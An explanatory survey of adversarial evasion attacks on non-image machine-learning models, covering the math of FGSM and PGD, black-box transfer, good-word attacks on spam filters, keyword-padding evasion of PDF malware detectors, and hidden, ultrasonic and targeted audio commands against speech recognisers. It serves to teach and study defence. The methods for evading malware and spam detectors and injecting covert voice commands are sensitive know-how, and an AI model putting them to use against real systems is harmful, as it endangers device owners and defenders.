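# Adversarial attacks on networks that do not process images, and why they matter for critical systems

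## What an adversarial attack is, and what changes when the input is not an image

In machine learning, an adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it as something else. Researchers have found the same weakness in models that transcribe speech, detect malicious programs, monitor network traffic, assess patients and loan applicants, play games and control machines. A hospital, bank or power company that relies on such a model needs to know both how often it errs on ordinary inputs and how it behaves when someone is trying to make it err.

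The altered input is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a modified input that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) to define it as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the mistake follows. If only successful attempts counted, every adversarial example would succeed by definition, and nobody could measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs for which the attack reaches its goal. Goodfellow also does not require the change to be small, which matters a good deal when the input is not an image.

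An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing, is a separate subject, and so is hacking with the help of AI. A criminal who uses a language model to find holes in a company's software is attacking the software, whereas an evasion attack targets the model itself and may not require the attacker to use any AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 lists securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks as distinct, though overlapping, areas of work.

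### The attacker's problem

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, *x*, and computes a score for each possible label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, *θ*, to make a quantity called the loss small. The loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) measures how badly the model's answer on *x* fits the correct label *y*. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and works on the input, with the opposite aim. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

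$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here *δ* is the change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The limit that defines *S* is called the perturbation budget. For images, researchers often let each pixel change by at most a small amount *ε*. Other budgets cap the overall size of the change or the number of values that may change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "harmless" from a virus scanner, minimises the loss for that answer instead.

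Solving this problem exactly is hard for a neural network, so attackers approximate. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields this list cheaply too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only the signs of its entries:

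$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises every input value with a positive gradient entry by *ε* and lowers every value with a negative entry by *ε*, using the whole budget in a single step. On a simple linear classifier, this is the worst change the budget allows. On a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction that looked best at the start may not remain best for the whole step.

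Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps, of size *α*, and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves the input back to the nearest point within the budget if a step has carried it outside. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. FGSM amounts to one large step of PGD. To test PGD, Mądry and colleagues took five images and started it from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

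### How images made the subject famous

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a given picture that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They found one every time, and it was almost invisible. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They also compared these changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Networks still classified 51% of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but classified none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size.

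The result became famous partly because of its timing. By about 2013, as Goodfellow recalls, networks had begun to match people on several benchmark tests, so a mistake that no person would make had become surprising. The phenomenon was older. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004, and their group published a gradient-based attack in 2013 that started from spam and malware.

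Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial attacks work because networks behave too much like linear models, not because they are highly nonlinear with rare pockets of error, as an early guess had it. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If each of *n* inputs shifts by *ε* in the harmful direction, the model's score changes by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with *n* even though the limit on each input stays the same. In their tests, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong after FGSM changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% under the same limit, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

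### Average accuracy and worst-case behaviour

The same arithmetic applies to any model with many inputs. Suppose a monitor in an industrial plant takes in 400 sensor values, multiplies each by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and adds the products to get a score. It raises an alarm when the score is above zero. During one fault, the score is 1.0.

An attacker who can shift every reading by 0.1 lowers those with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. Each shift reduces the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which no operator would notice. Together, the 400 shifts reduce it by 2.0, to −1.0, so the alarm does not sound.

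If ordinary noise moves each reading by the same 0.1, up or down at random, the individual effects are as large as before but mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of *n* independent effects grows only with the square root of *n*, so the score moves by about 0.005 × √400 = 0.1. Noise would have to produce a deviation ten times its typical size to silence the alarm, so an engineer could test the monitor on millions of noisy recordings without ever seeing the alarm fail this way.

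Average accuracy and worst-case behaviour are therefore different properties, and testing the first reveals very little about the second. Average accuracy is the share of right answers on inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. Worst-case behaviour is what the model does at the most damaging input within the budget, which an attacker can choose. With the plant monitor's 400 sensors, the worst shift is 20 times the typical random one, and with 10,000 sensors it would be 100 times, because the ratio is the square root of the number of sensors. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived a similar gap for nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply. Goodfellow and colleagues found in practice that FGSM still caused errors on 86% to 90% of test digits after they trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, about as many as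 without the random perturbations. Goodfellow also points out that an attacker who has found one input that works can send it repeatedly, so a failure that would almost never arise by chance can occur on every attempt.

Linearity may not be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in deep networks. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction.

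Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, which keeps this interference small. An attacker can activate many at once, in combinations that "natural data never produces" (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025), and again many tiny effects add up to a large one. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose and fell with it. They could not control superposition in a full-sized image network, where they showed only that training for robustness reduced an indirect measure of it. The hypothesis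 is therefore plausible but unproven for real systems. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. The worked example holds whether or not the hypothesis is correct, because its model is actually linear.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a system is secure, or that someone has broken it, means little.

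In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and any defence. FGSM and PGD in their plain form are white-box attacks because they need the gradient. Few real attackers have this much access, but researchers study the white-box case to test a system against the worst adversary it could face, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

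In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's answers, or has no access to the model at all. One method is to send the target many slightly different inputs and use its answers to work out how to change the input. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other method is to build or obtain a surrogate model that does the same job, run a white-box attack against it, and send the resulting inputs to the target.

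The second method depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack made against one model to work on another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it in 2013 by splitting 60,000 digits in half and training networks on each half. Adversarial digits made for one network fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. When the team enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, these rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the digits. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks transfer because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's.

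An attacker can make transfer more likely by training the surrogate on the target's outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers set up a digit classifier on Amazon's machine-learning service, sent it 800 queries, and trained a surrogate on the outputs. Amazon's model then misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made against the surrogate. Conditions were favourable, because the budget was large and the target turned out to be a linear model, like the surrogate. But the attack did as well on a Google service whose method the researchers could not identify. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of attacks that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. The type of surrogate also matters. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks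 and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every kind of model tested except decision trees.

Biggio and Roli note that even in a "black-box" attack, despite the name, the attacker must at least know what kind of evidence the model uses. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never executes does nothing against a detector that judges programs by their behaviour when they run.

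### Two terms for defence

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it by placing the attacker's problem inside the trainer's. With *N* training examples, the trainer solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each example. The outer part picks the parameters that keep the resulting loss low on average over all the examples. In practice, the trainer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch and uses the attacked versions to update the parameters.

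Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated budget alters the output. For example, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built an image classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 49% against any change of overall size below 0.5 (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

How well such methods hold up is a long story, but both definitions rest on *S*, and outside images *S* is the hard part.

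### Text, programs and sensors

Images are unusually convenient for an attacker because each pixel's value can change slightly, independently of the others, and the result is still a picture. Researchers also kept the changes small so that they could assume the original label was still correct without looking at the altered image again. Goodfellow calls the contest between attackers and defenders under this limit a "toy game", useful for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. For malware, he suggests, the natural limit is that a change must preserve what the code does.

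Text is discrete. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "approve" to "deny", so a small step along the gradient does not produce a new word, and the attacker has to search among substitutions, insertions and misspellings. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning, in which case the model may be right to change its answer. Program code is also discrete, and it is easier to break, since one wrong byte can stop a program from running. Attackers therefore often only add code, such as instructions that never execute. In a table of transactions or patient records, the attacker cannot change some fields, and others depend on each other, as a total depends on its parts.

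Sensor values are continuous, like pixels, but they have to obey physics. The level in a tank, for example, must agree with what has flowed in and out. Suppose the plant monitor's 400 sensors form 200 pairs, each measuring one quantity, and operators compare the two readings in each pair. The attacker then has to shift both readings together. If their weights have the same sign, the pair still contributes 0.01, but if the signs differ, the two effects cancel. If the signs are random, about half the pairs contribute nothing, and the largest possible shift in the score shrinks from 2.0 to 1.0. This helps the defender, but a shift of 1.0 is still just enough to bring a score of 1.0 down to the threshold.

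Requiring a change to be "too small to see" makes little sense for most of these inputs. Nobody looks at network packets one by one, and a malware author does not mind if the disguised program is twice as large, so long as it works. Biggio and Roli call the belief that adversarial examples must be minimal the main misconception about evasion. A sensible attacker uses the whole budget of allowed changes to get a confident wrong answer. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring how accuracy falls as the budget grows, so that the result does not depend on one arbitrary limit.

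### Feature space and problem space

Before a malware detector classifies a program, software converts the program into numbers, for example a list of ones and zeros that records which permissions it requests and which web addresses it contains. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the standard account of how this conversion affects an attack. The real objects, here programs, make up the problem space, and the lists of numbers make up the feature space. A feature mapping *φ* converts an object *z* into its features *x* = *φ*(*z*).

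FGSM and PGD operate on the features *x*. They may produce features *x* + *δ* that a detector would pass, but the attacker still needs an actual program with those features, and the mapping *φ* from programs to features usually cannot be inverted or differentiated. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It hardly arises with images, because the gradient can pass through the network back to the pixels.

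The finished object also has to meet four conditions:

- The attacker can make it with the transformations available, such as adding code but not removing it.
- It keeps the meaning or function of the original.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It survives routine processing, such as a noise filter for sound or a tool that strips unused code from programs.

Meeting these conditions also changes features the attacker did not intend to change. To insert a call to a system function, for instance, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as *η*, so the altered object ends up at *x* + *δ* + *η* instead of *x* + *δ*. These side effects may help the attack or ruin it, and the attacker can seldom compute them in advance. Attackers therefore have to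 search for changes that work. Some mutate the object at random and keep the successful changes, while others use the gradient as a rough guide to which real changes to try.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but not sufficient. If no permitted change to the feature values fools the model, no real object will. If some change does, a real object with those values may still not exist. It is certain to exist only when the attacker can set the features to any permitted values, as with the pixels of a digital image. An attack success rate computed on feature vectors can therefore overstate the danger by counting programs that could not run and readings that no plant could produce. It can also understate the danger when the researcher adopts a tight limit on the size of changes from image research, which a real attacker would have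 no reason to follow.

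## 2004 to 2013: Spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files

Attackers can alter emails more easily than programs, because adding words to a message doesn't break it. By 2003, spammers were already writing messages to get past filters that learn from examples. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003), a programmer and early advocate of such filters, saw only two ways to do this, which were to add more innocent words or use fewer incriminating ones. Spammers were trying both, but neither had worked yet, and Graham was still catching over 99.7% of his spam.

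### How a word filter adds up evidence

Most learning spam filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and gives a new message the score

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The first term reflects the proportion of mail that is spam. Each word *w* adds a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent evidence. The result is a linear model, like the plant monitor with its 400 sensors.

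Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and that the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed nine to one. With natural logarithms, this puts the threshold at a score of 2.2. The filter has learned these invented weights:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 10% | 0.5% | +3.0 |
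| free | 20% | 4% | +1.6 |
| click | 24% | 6% | +1.4 |
| meeting | 2% | 6% | −1.1 |
| agenda | 0.5% | 1.5% | −1.1 |
| attached | 3% | 9% | −1.1 |
| Thursday | 1% | 3% | −1.1 |

A message with the first three words scores 6.0, or odds of about 400 to one that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds innocent words below it. "Meeting", "agenda" and "attached" lower the score to 2.7, which is still too high. Adding "Thursday" lowers it to 1.6, and the filter lets the message through. The four words have nothing to do with the rest of the text, but this doesn't affect the score.

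### Graham-Cumming's experiments

The spammer in this example knew the weights. Graham had argued in December 2002 that real spammers could not know them, because the words that best identify a person's legitimate mail are the names of their friends and the jargon of their job, which differ between recipients. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested this argument on his own program and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004.

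Graham-Cumming's first attack added random words to a short spam message. He later reported in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In his second attack, each message also contained a remote image. When the recipient's mail program fetched the image, the sender learned that the message had arrived and trained a second Bayesian filter on its random words. After 10,000 messages to one person, the second filter had identified a small set of words that would get spam past the first.

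Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images. Microsoft soon made Outlook Express block images from unknown senders by default, as Atwood noted with relief in *POPFile vs. POPFile*. In *spam classification breaker*, an online discussion that February, Graham-Cumming (2004) described an easier way to find good words. He said he had also collected uncommon words from web pages around his own email address, and about 40% of them had appeared only in his legitimate mail. This worked less well than the feedback attack, and he tried it on just one mailbox, but it weakened Graham's argument that a spammer has no way to guess a recipient's vocabulary.

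Results also varied from filter to filter. Graham-Cumming describes tests by Wittel and Wu, also from 2004, in which random words failed against CRM-114, but 100 of them were enough to get a message past SpamBayes, as were 50 common English words. Critics objected that the test messages had almost no header information, which most real filters rely on heavily.

### A game between filter and spammer

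Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the contest a mathematical form. In their game, every change to a message costs the spammer something, and every delivered message is worth something. If a message *x* scores above the threshold by an amount gap(*x*), the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

$$\min \sum_i W_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \Delta_i \geq \text{gap}(x)$$

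Here *W<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of change *i*, and Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much it lowers the score. In the example above, the gap is 3.8 and each innocent word lowers the score by 1.1, so the lowest-cost solution is four words. If the minimum cost exceeds the value of a delivery, the spammer leaves the message as it is.

For each incoming message, the filter then identifies the spam messages that an optimal spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities. It therefore treats an innocent-looking message as suspicious if it is just what a spammer would have produced by disguising spam.

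Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They let the spammer add up to 20 words. An ordinary naive Bayes filter, tuned to treat a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam, missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

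The filter's recovery was near-perfect largely because it knew the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest for many rounds with added words, it did not stabilize. Words that spammers used heavily stopped being signs of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and spammers returned to them.

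### Good words without inside knowledge

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and devised efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they measured how well a spammer could evade filters using only public information or test messages. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters give each word a weight, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

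Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. The most common English words helped, but a spammer would have needed at least 845 of them. A spammer could get a much better list by choosing words that were far more frequent in a public collection of ordinary writing than in a public collection of spam. The best collection of ordinary writing for attacking naive Bayes was a set of Reuters news articles from 1987.

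A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better still by sending test messages through it. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second word by word until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is just barely classified as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that makes the filter accept the message is a good word. A longer version of the method also identifies the strongest good words.

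From the filters' weights, Lowd and Meek calculated how many added words would release half of the spam that each filter blocked:

| Source of the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek point out that it would be reasonable to send even 100,000 test messages, more than the nearly 70,000 here, to get 10 million messages delivered. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were easier to beat.

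On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But a spammer who could send test messages could beat it far more easily, because it relied on a few very large weights. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the change in score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek forced the weights to be smaller, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on normal mail.

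Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. In a separate test, they added up to 100 good words to each spam message. The amount of spam blocked fell by between 63% and 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. They then retrained both filters on attacked messages labelled as spam, an early form of adversarial training, and the filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the old word lists. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

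### Malicious PDF files

All these attacks targeted linear models, and the theory covered little beyond them. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier work on evasion left out most of the interesting nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. A classifier with a curved boundary has no fixed list of good words, because the effect of each change depends on what else the input contains. This gave researchers reason to hope that such classifiers would be harder to evade.

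In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (September 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested that hope on detectors of malicious PDF files. PDFs are popular for spreading malware because they can carry scripts and even whole programs. A PDF consists of objects, and keywords specify each object's type. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file and classified the file by those counts.

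An attacker cannot change these counts freely. Removing an embedded object and its keywords is likely to corrupt the file. Adding objects is easy, because the format allows anyone to append a new version of the document to the existing file. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the counts rise but never fall:

$$\min_{x} \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \geq x^0, \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max}$$

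The vector *x*<sup>0</sup> holds the keyword counts of the original malicious file, and *g*(*x*) is the detector's score, which is positive for files it considers malicious. The distance *d* is the number of keywords added, so *d*<sub>max</sub> is the perturbation budget. The attack uses gradient descent, at each step adding the keyword that should lower the score most according to the gradient of *g*. It continues past the point where the detector first accepts the file, since a defender could catch a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly.

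With PDF files, unlike in most problem spaces, an attacker can work backwards from features to a real object. To raise the count of a harmless keyword, for example, the attacker can insert comments or blank pages until the count is high enough.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half for training and half for testing. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files and increased the budget from 0 to 50 added keywords. Three kinds of detector behaved quite differently:

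- **Linear support vector machine.** A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The linear version missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack simply repeated the most innocent keyword up to a cap of 100 and then moved on to the next.
- **SVM with a curved boundary.** This version scores a file by its similarity to particular training files. Its detection rate also fell as the budget grew, but more slowly.
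- **Neural network.** At first, the networks seemed much more robust. But the attack had merely stalled. Far from the boundary, a network's score is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

To get the attack moving again, Biggio and colleagues gave it a second aim, which was to make the file resemble known legitimate files:

$$\min_{x} \; g(x) - \lambda \, \hat{p}(x \mid \text{legitimate})$$

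The term *p̂* estimates how common files like *x* are among legitimate ones, and *λ* sets the weight of this estimate. The extra term slowed the attack on linear SVMs because it made the attacker take a less direct path. Against neural networks, the attack succeeded on many files only with the extra term, so an engineer who had tried only the plain attack would have wrongly concluded that the networks were safe.

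The team repeated the attack without access to the detector's parameters or training data. The attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, and had 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the detector. The team trained a surrogate on the detector's outputs for these 100 files, then made files to evade the surrogate. These files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge. In 2019, researchers used a surrogate in a similar way against a commercial email filter.

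A thousand files is a small sample, and a detector that also examined the scripts inside a file would be harder to evade than one that only counts keywords. Biggio and colleagues questioned whether structure alone can reveal a malicious PDF. They suggested drawing the boundary tightly around legitimate files, so that an attacker would have to imitate them closely while still including a working exploit, though they expected this to cause more false alarms. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits the experiment with the first evidence that attackers can evade malware detectors with curved (nonlinear) boundaries, contrary to an earlier report.

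### What researchers expected by 2013

People who built spam filters expected spammers to try to manipulate them. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that most filter developers had once trusted Bayesian filters, which learn from data, to defeat spammers, but then found that they still had to keep countering new tricks. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began to put their text inside images in 2005. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added random noise to the images to make the text harder for the software to read.

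By 2013, computer security researchers had sorted attacks on learning systems into categories and held regular workshops on them, including one in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But machine-learning researchers still usually measured only average accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues had observed in 2004 that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume the data does not react to the person analysing it, and Lowd and Meek had found that most evaluations of spam filters ignored adversaries, even though spammers were attacking those filters every day. Image-recognition researchers had even less reason to test for manipulation, since nobody was known to be attacking their models. After the image results of 2013 and 2014, many of them treated the subject as new, and Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers dated the whole field from 2014.

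## Speech recognition, from 2016

A digital recording, like a digital image, is a long list of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly without affecting the others. Controlling the output is harder for speech than for images, because an image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a speech recogniser writes out a whole sentence. An attacker who wants a phone to carry out a particular command has to make the recogniser output every word of it.

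### How a recogniser turns sound into text

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser. DeepSpeech receives each second of sound as 16,000 numbers. Software splits the recording into 50 frames per second and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that describe its dominant frequencies. For each frame, a neural network then assigns a probability to each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, a space and a blank.

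To get text from these symbols, the software merges repeats and then deletes the blanks. With a blank written as "·", three frames can spell "no" in five ways: nno, noo, n·o, ·no and no·. The probability of a text is the sum over all the ways to spell it:

$$P(\text{text} \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} \prod_i f_i(\pi_i)$$

Here *π* is one way of spelling the text across the frames, and *f<sub>i</sub>*(*π<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that the network gives to the symbol *π<sub>i</sub>* at frame *i*. The negative logarithm of the sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Developers train the network by minimising this loss for the correct text, but an attacker can minimise it for a different text.

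Newer recognisers such as Whisper write text one token at a time from a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, but the attacker still has to control the whole sequence. An attack that got each character of a 20-character command right 95% of the time, independently, would produce the full command only 36% of the time. Causing just any mistake is easier, but a single misspelt word is rarely useful to an attacker.

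### Commands that people cannot understand

The first attacks used newly made sounds instead of altering existing recordings. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) made sounds that a device would recognize as speech but its owner would hear as noise.

In the black-box attack, the researchers reduced a spoken command to the frequency features that speech recognisers use, then rebuilt a sound from those features alone. This removed much of what people rely on to understand speech. They adjusted the settings by hand until Google's recogniser still accepted the result but they could no longer understand it themselves. They then played the garbled commands to two smartphones about three metres away, over background noise. The phones recognised 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of normal ones. Paid listeners understood 41% of the garbled commands and 81% of the normal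 ones.

Listeners understood some garbled commands far better than others. The phones recognised a garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, while listeners understood it only 22% of the time. But listeners understood 94% of the garbled "call 911" recordings, which the team had thought were unintelligible.

The white-box attack targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. The team shortened each speech sound from the usual dozen or so frames to about four, which hardly affected Sphinx but made the speech much harder for people to understand. They also played and re-recorded the sound while optimising it, to correct for distortion by the loudspeaker. One command took 32 hours to make and worked 82 times out of 100 when played from half a metre away in a quiet room. Listeners transcribed such commands 377 times and got the meaning right once. When the team put a garbled phrase between two spoken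 ones, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

Reporters had less success with the published clips. In Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017), the phone once transcribed a hidden request for its location as "Frank Ocean". In *Demonic Garbled Voices Can Hijack Smartphones*, Wagenseil could not get any clip to work, possibly because the laptop's speakers were too quiet.

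### Commands that people cannot hear

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands silent to people by moving them into ultrasound, above 20 kHz. A recogniser should never receive such a signal, because the device filters out frequencies above the range of hearing. But the microphone comes before the filter, and its output is not exactly proportional to its input. Zhang and colleagues model it as

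$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2$$

The attacker takes a voice command *m*(*t*) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f<sub>c</sub>*, so that *s*<sub>in</sub> = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*f<sub>c</sub>t*). Squaring this signal gives

$$s_{\text{in}}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + m)^2 \cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The second term is ultrasonic, and the filter removes it. The first expands to ½ + *m* + ½*m*², which contains the original voice command, *m*, at audible frequencies. The microphone has therefore produced a voice signal that nobody in the room could have heard.

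From that point, the recogniser transcribes the command correctly. The attack still depends on the model accepting a slightly distorted voice as a person's and, on some devices, as the owner's. Zhang and colleagues trained Apple's Siri to respond to one synthetic voice, then tried the wake phrase in 89 others, and 35 of them activated it.

They tested 16 types of device, using a signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. The range varied enormously:

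| Device | Farthest command, once active (cm) | Farthest activation (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 | 110 |
| Amazon Echo | 165 | 165 |
| Apple Watch | 111 | 164 |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 | 56 |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 | 12 |
| Audi Q3 (navigation) | 10 | not tested |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 |

In parallel work, Song and Mittal (*Inaudible Voice Commands*, 2017) attacked an Android phone from three metres with 100% success and an Amazon Echo from two metres with 80% success. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that a later attack reached 7.6 metres with an array of ultrasonic speakers. An attacker therefore needs special equipment near the victim. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) report that hidden commands often worked only with specific microphones and speakers.

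### Any recording, any sentence

In early 2018, Carlini and Wagner were the first to show that a small change to an ordinary recording could make a neural recogniser transcribe it as any chosen sentence. The best earlier method, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded like the original, and its developers had concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images.

Their attack looks for a change *δ* to a recording *x* that produces the target text *t*:

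$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x + \delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \leq \tau$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second makes the target text more probable, and *c* balances the two. The limit *τ* is the perturbation budget. It applies to the loudness of the change relative to the recording, in decibels:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max|\delta|}{\max|x|}$$

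The attack starts with a high limit on how loud the change can be, finds a change that works, then lowers the limit and repeats until it cannot find a quieter one. It computes gradients through the whole system, from the text back to the individual sound samples.

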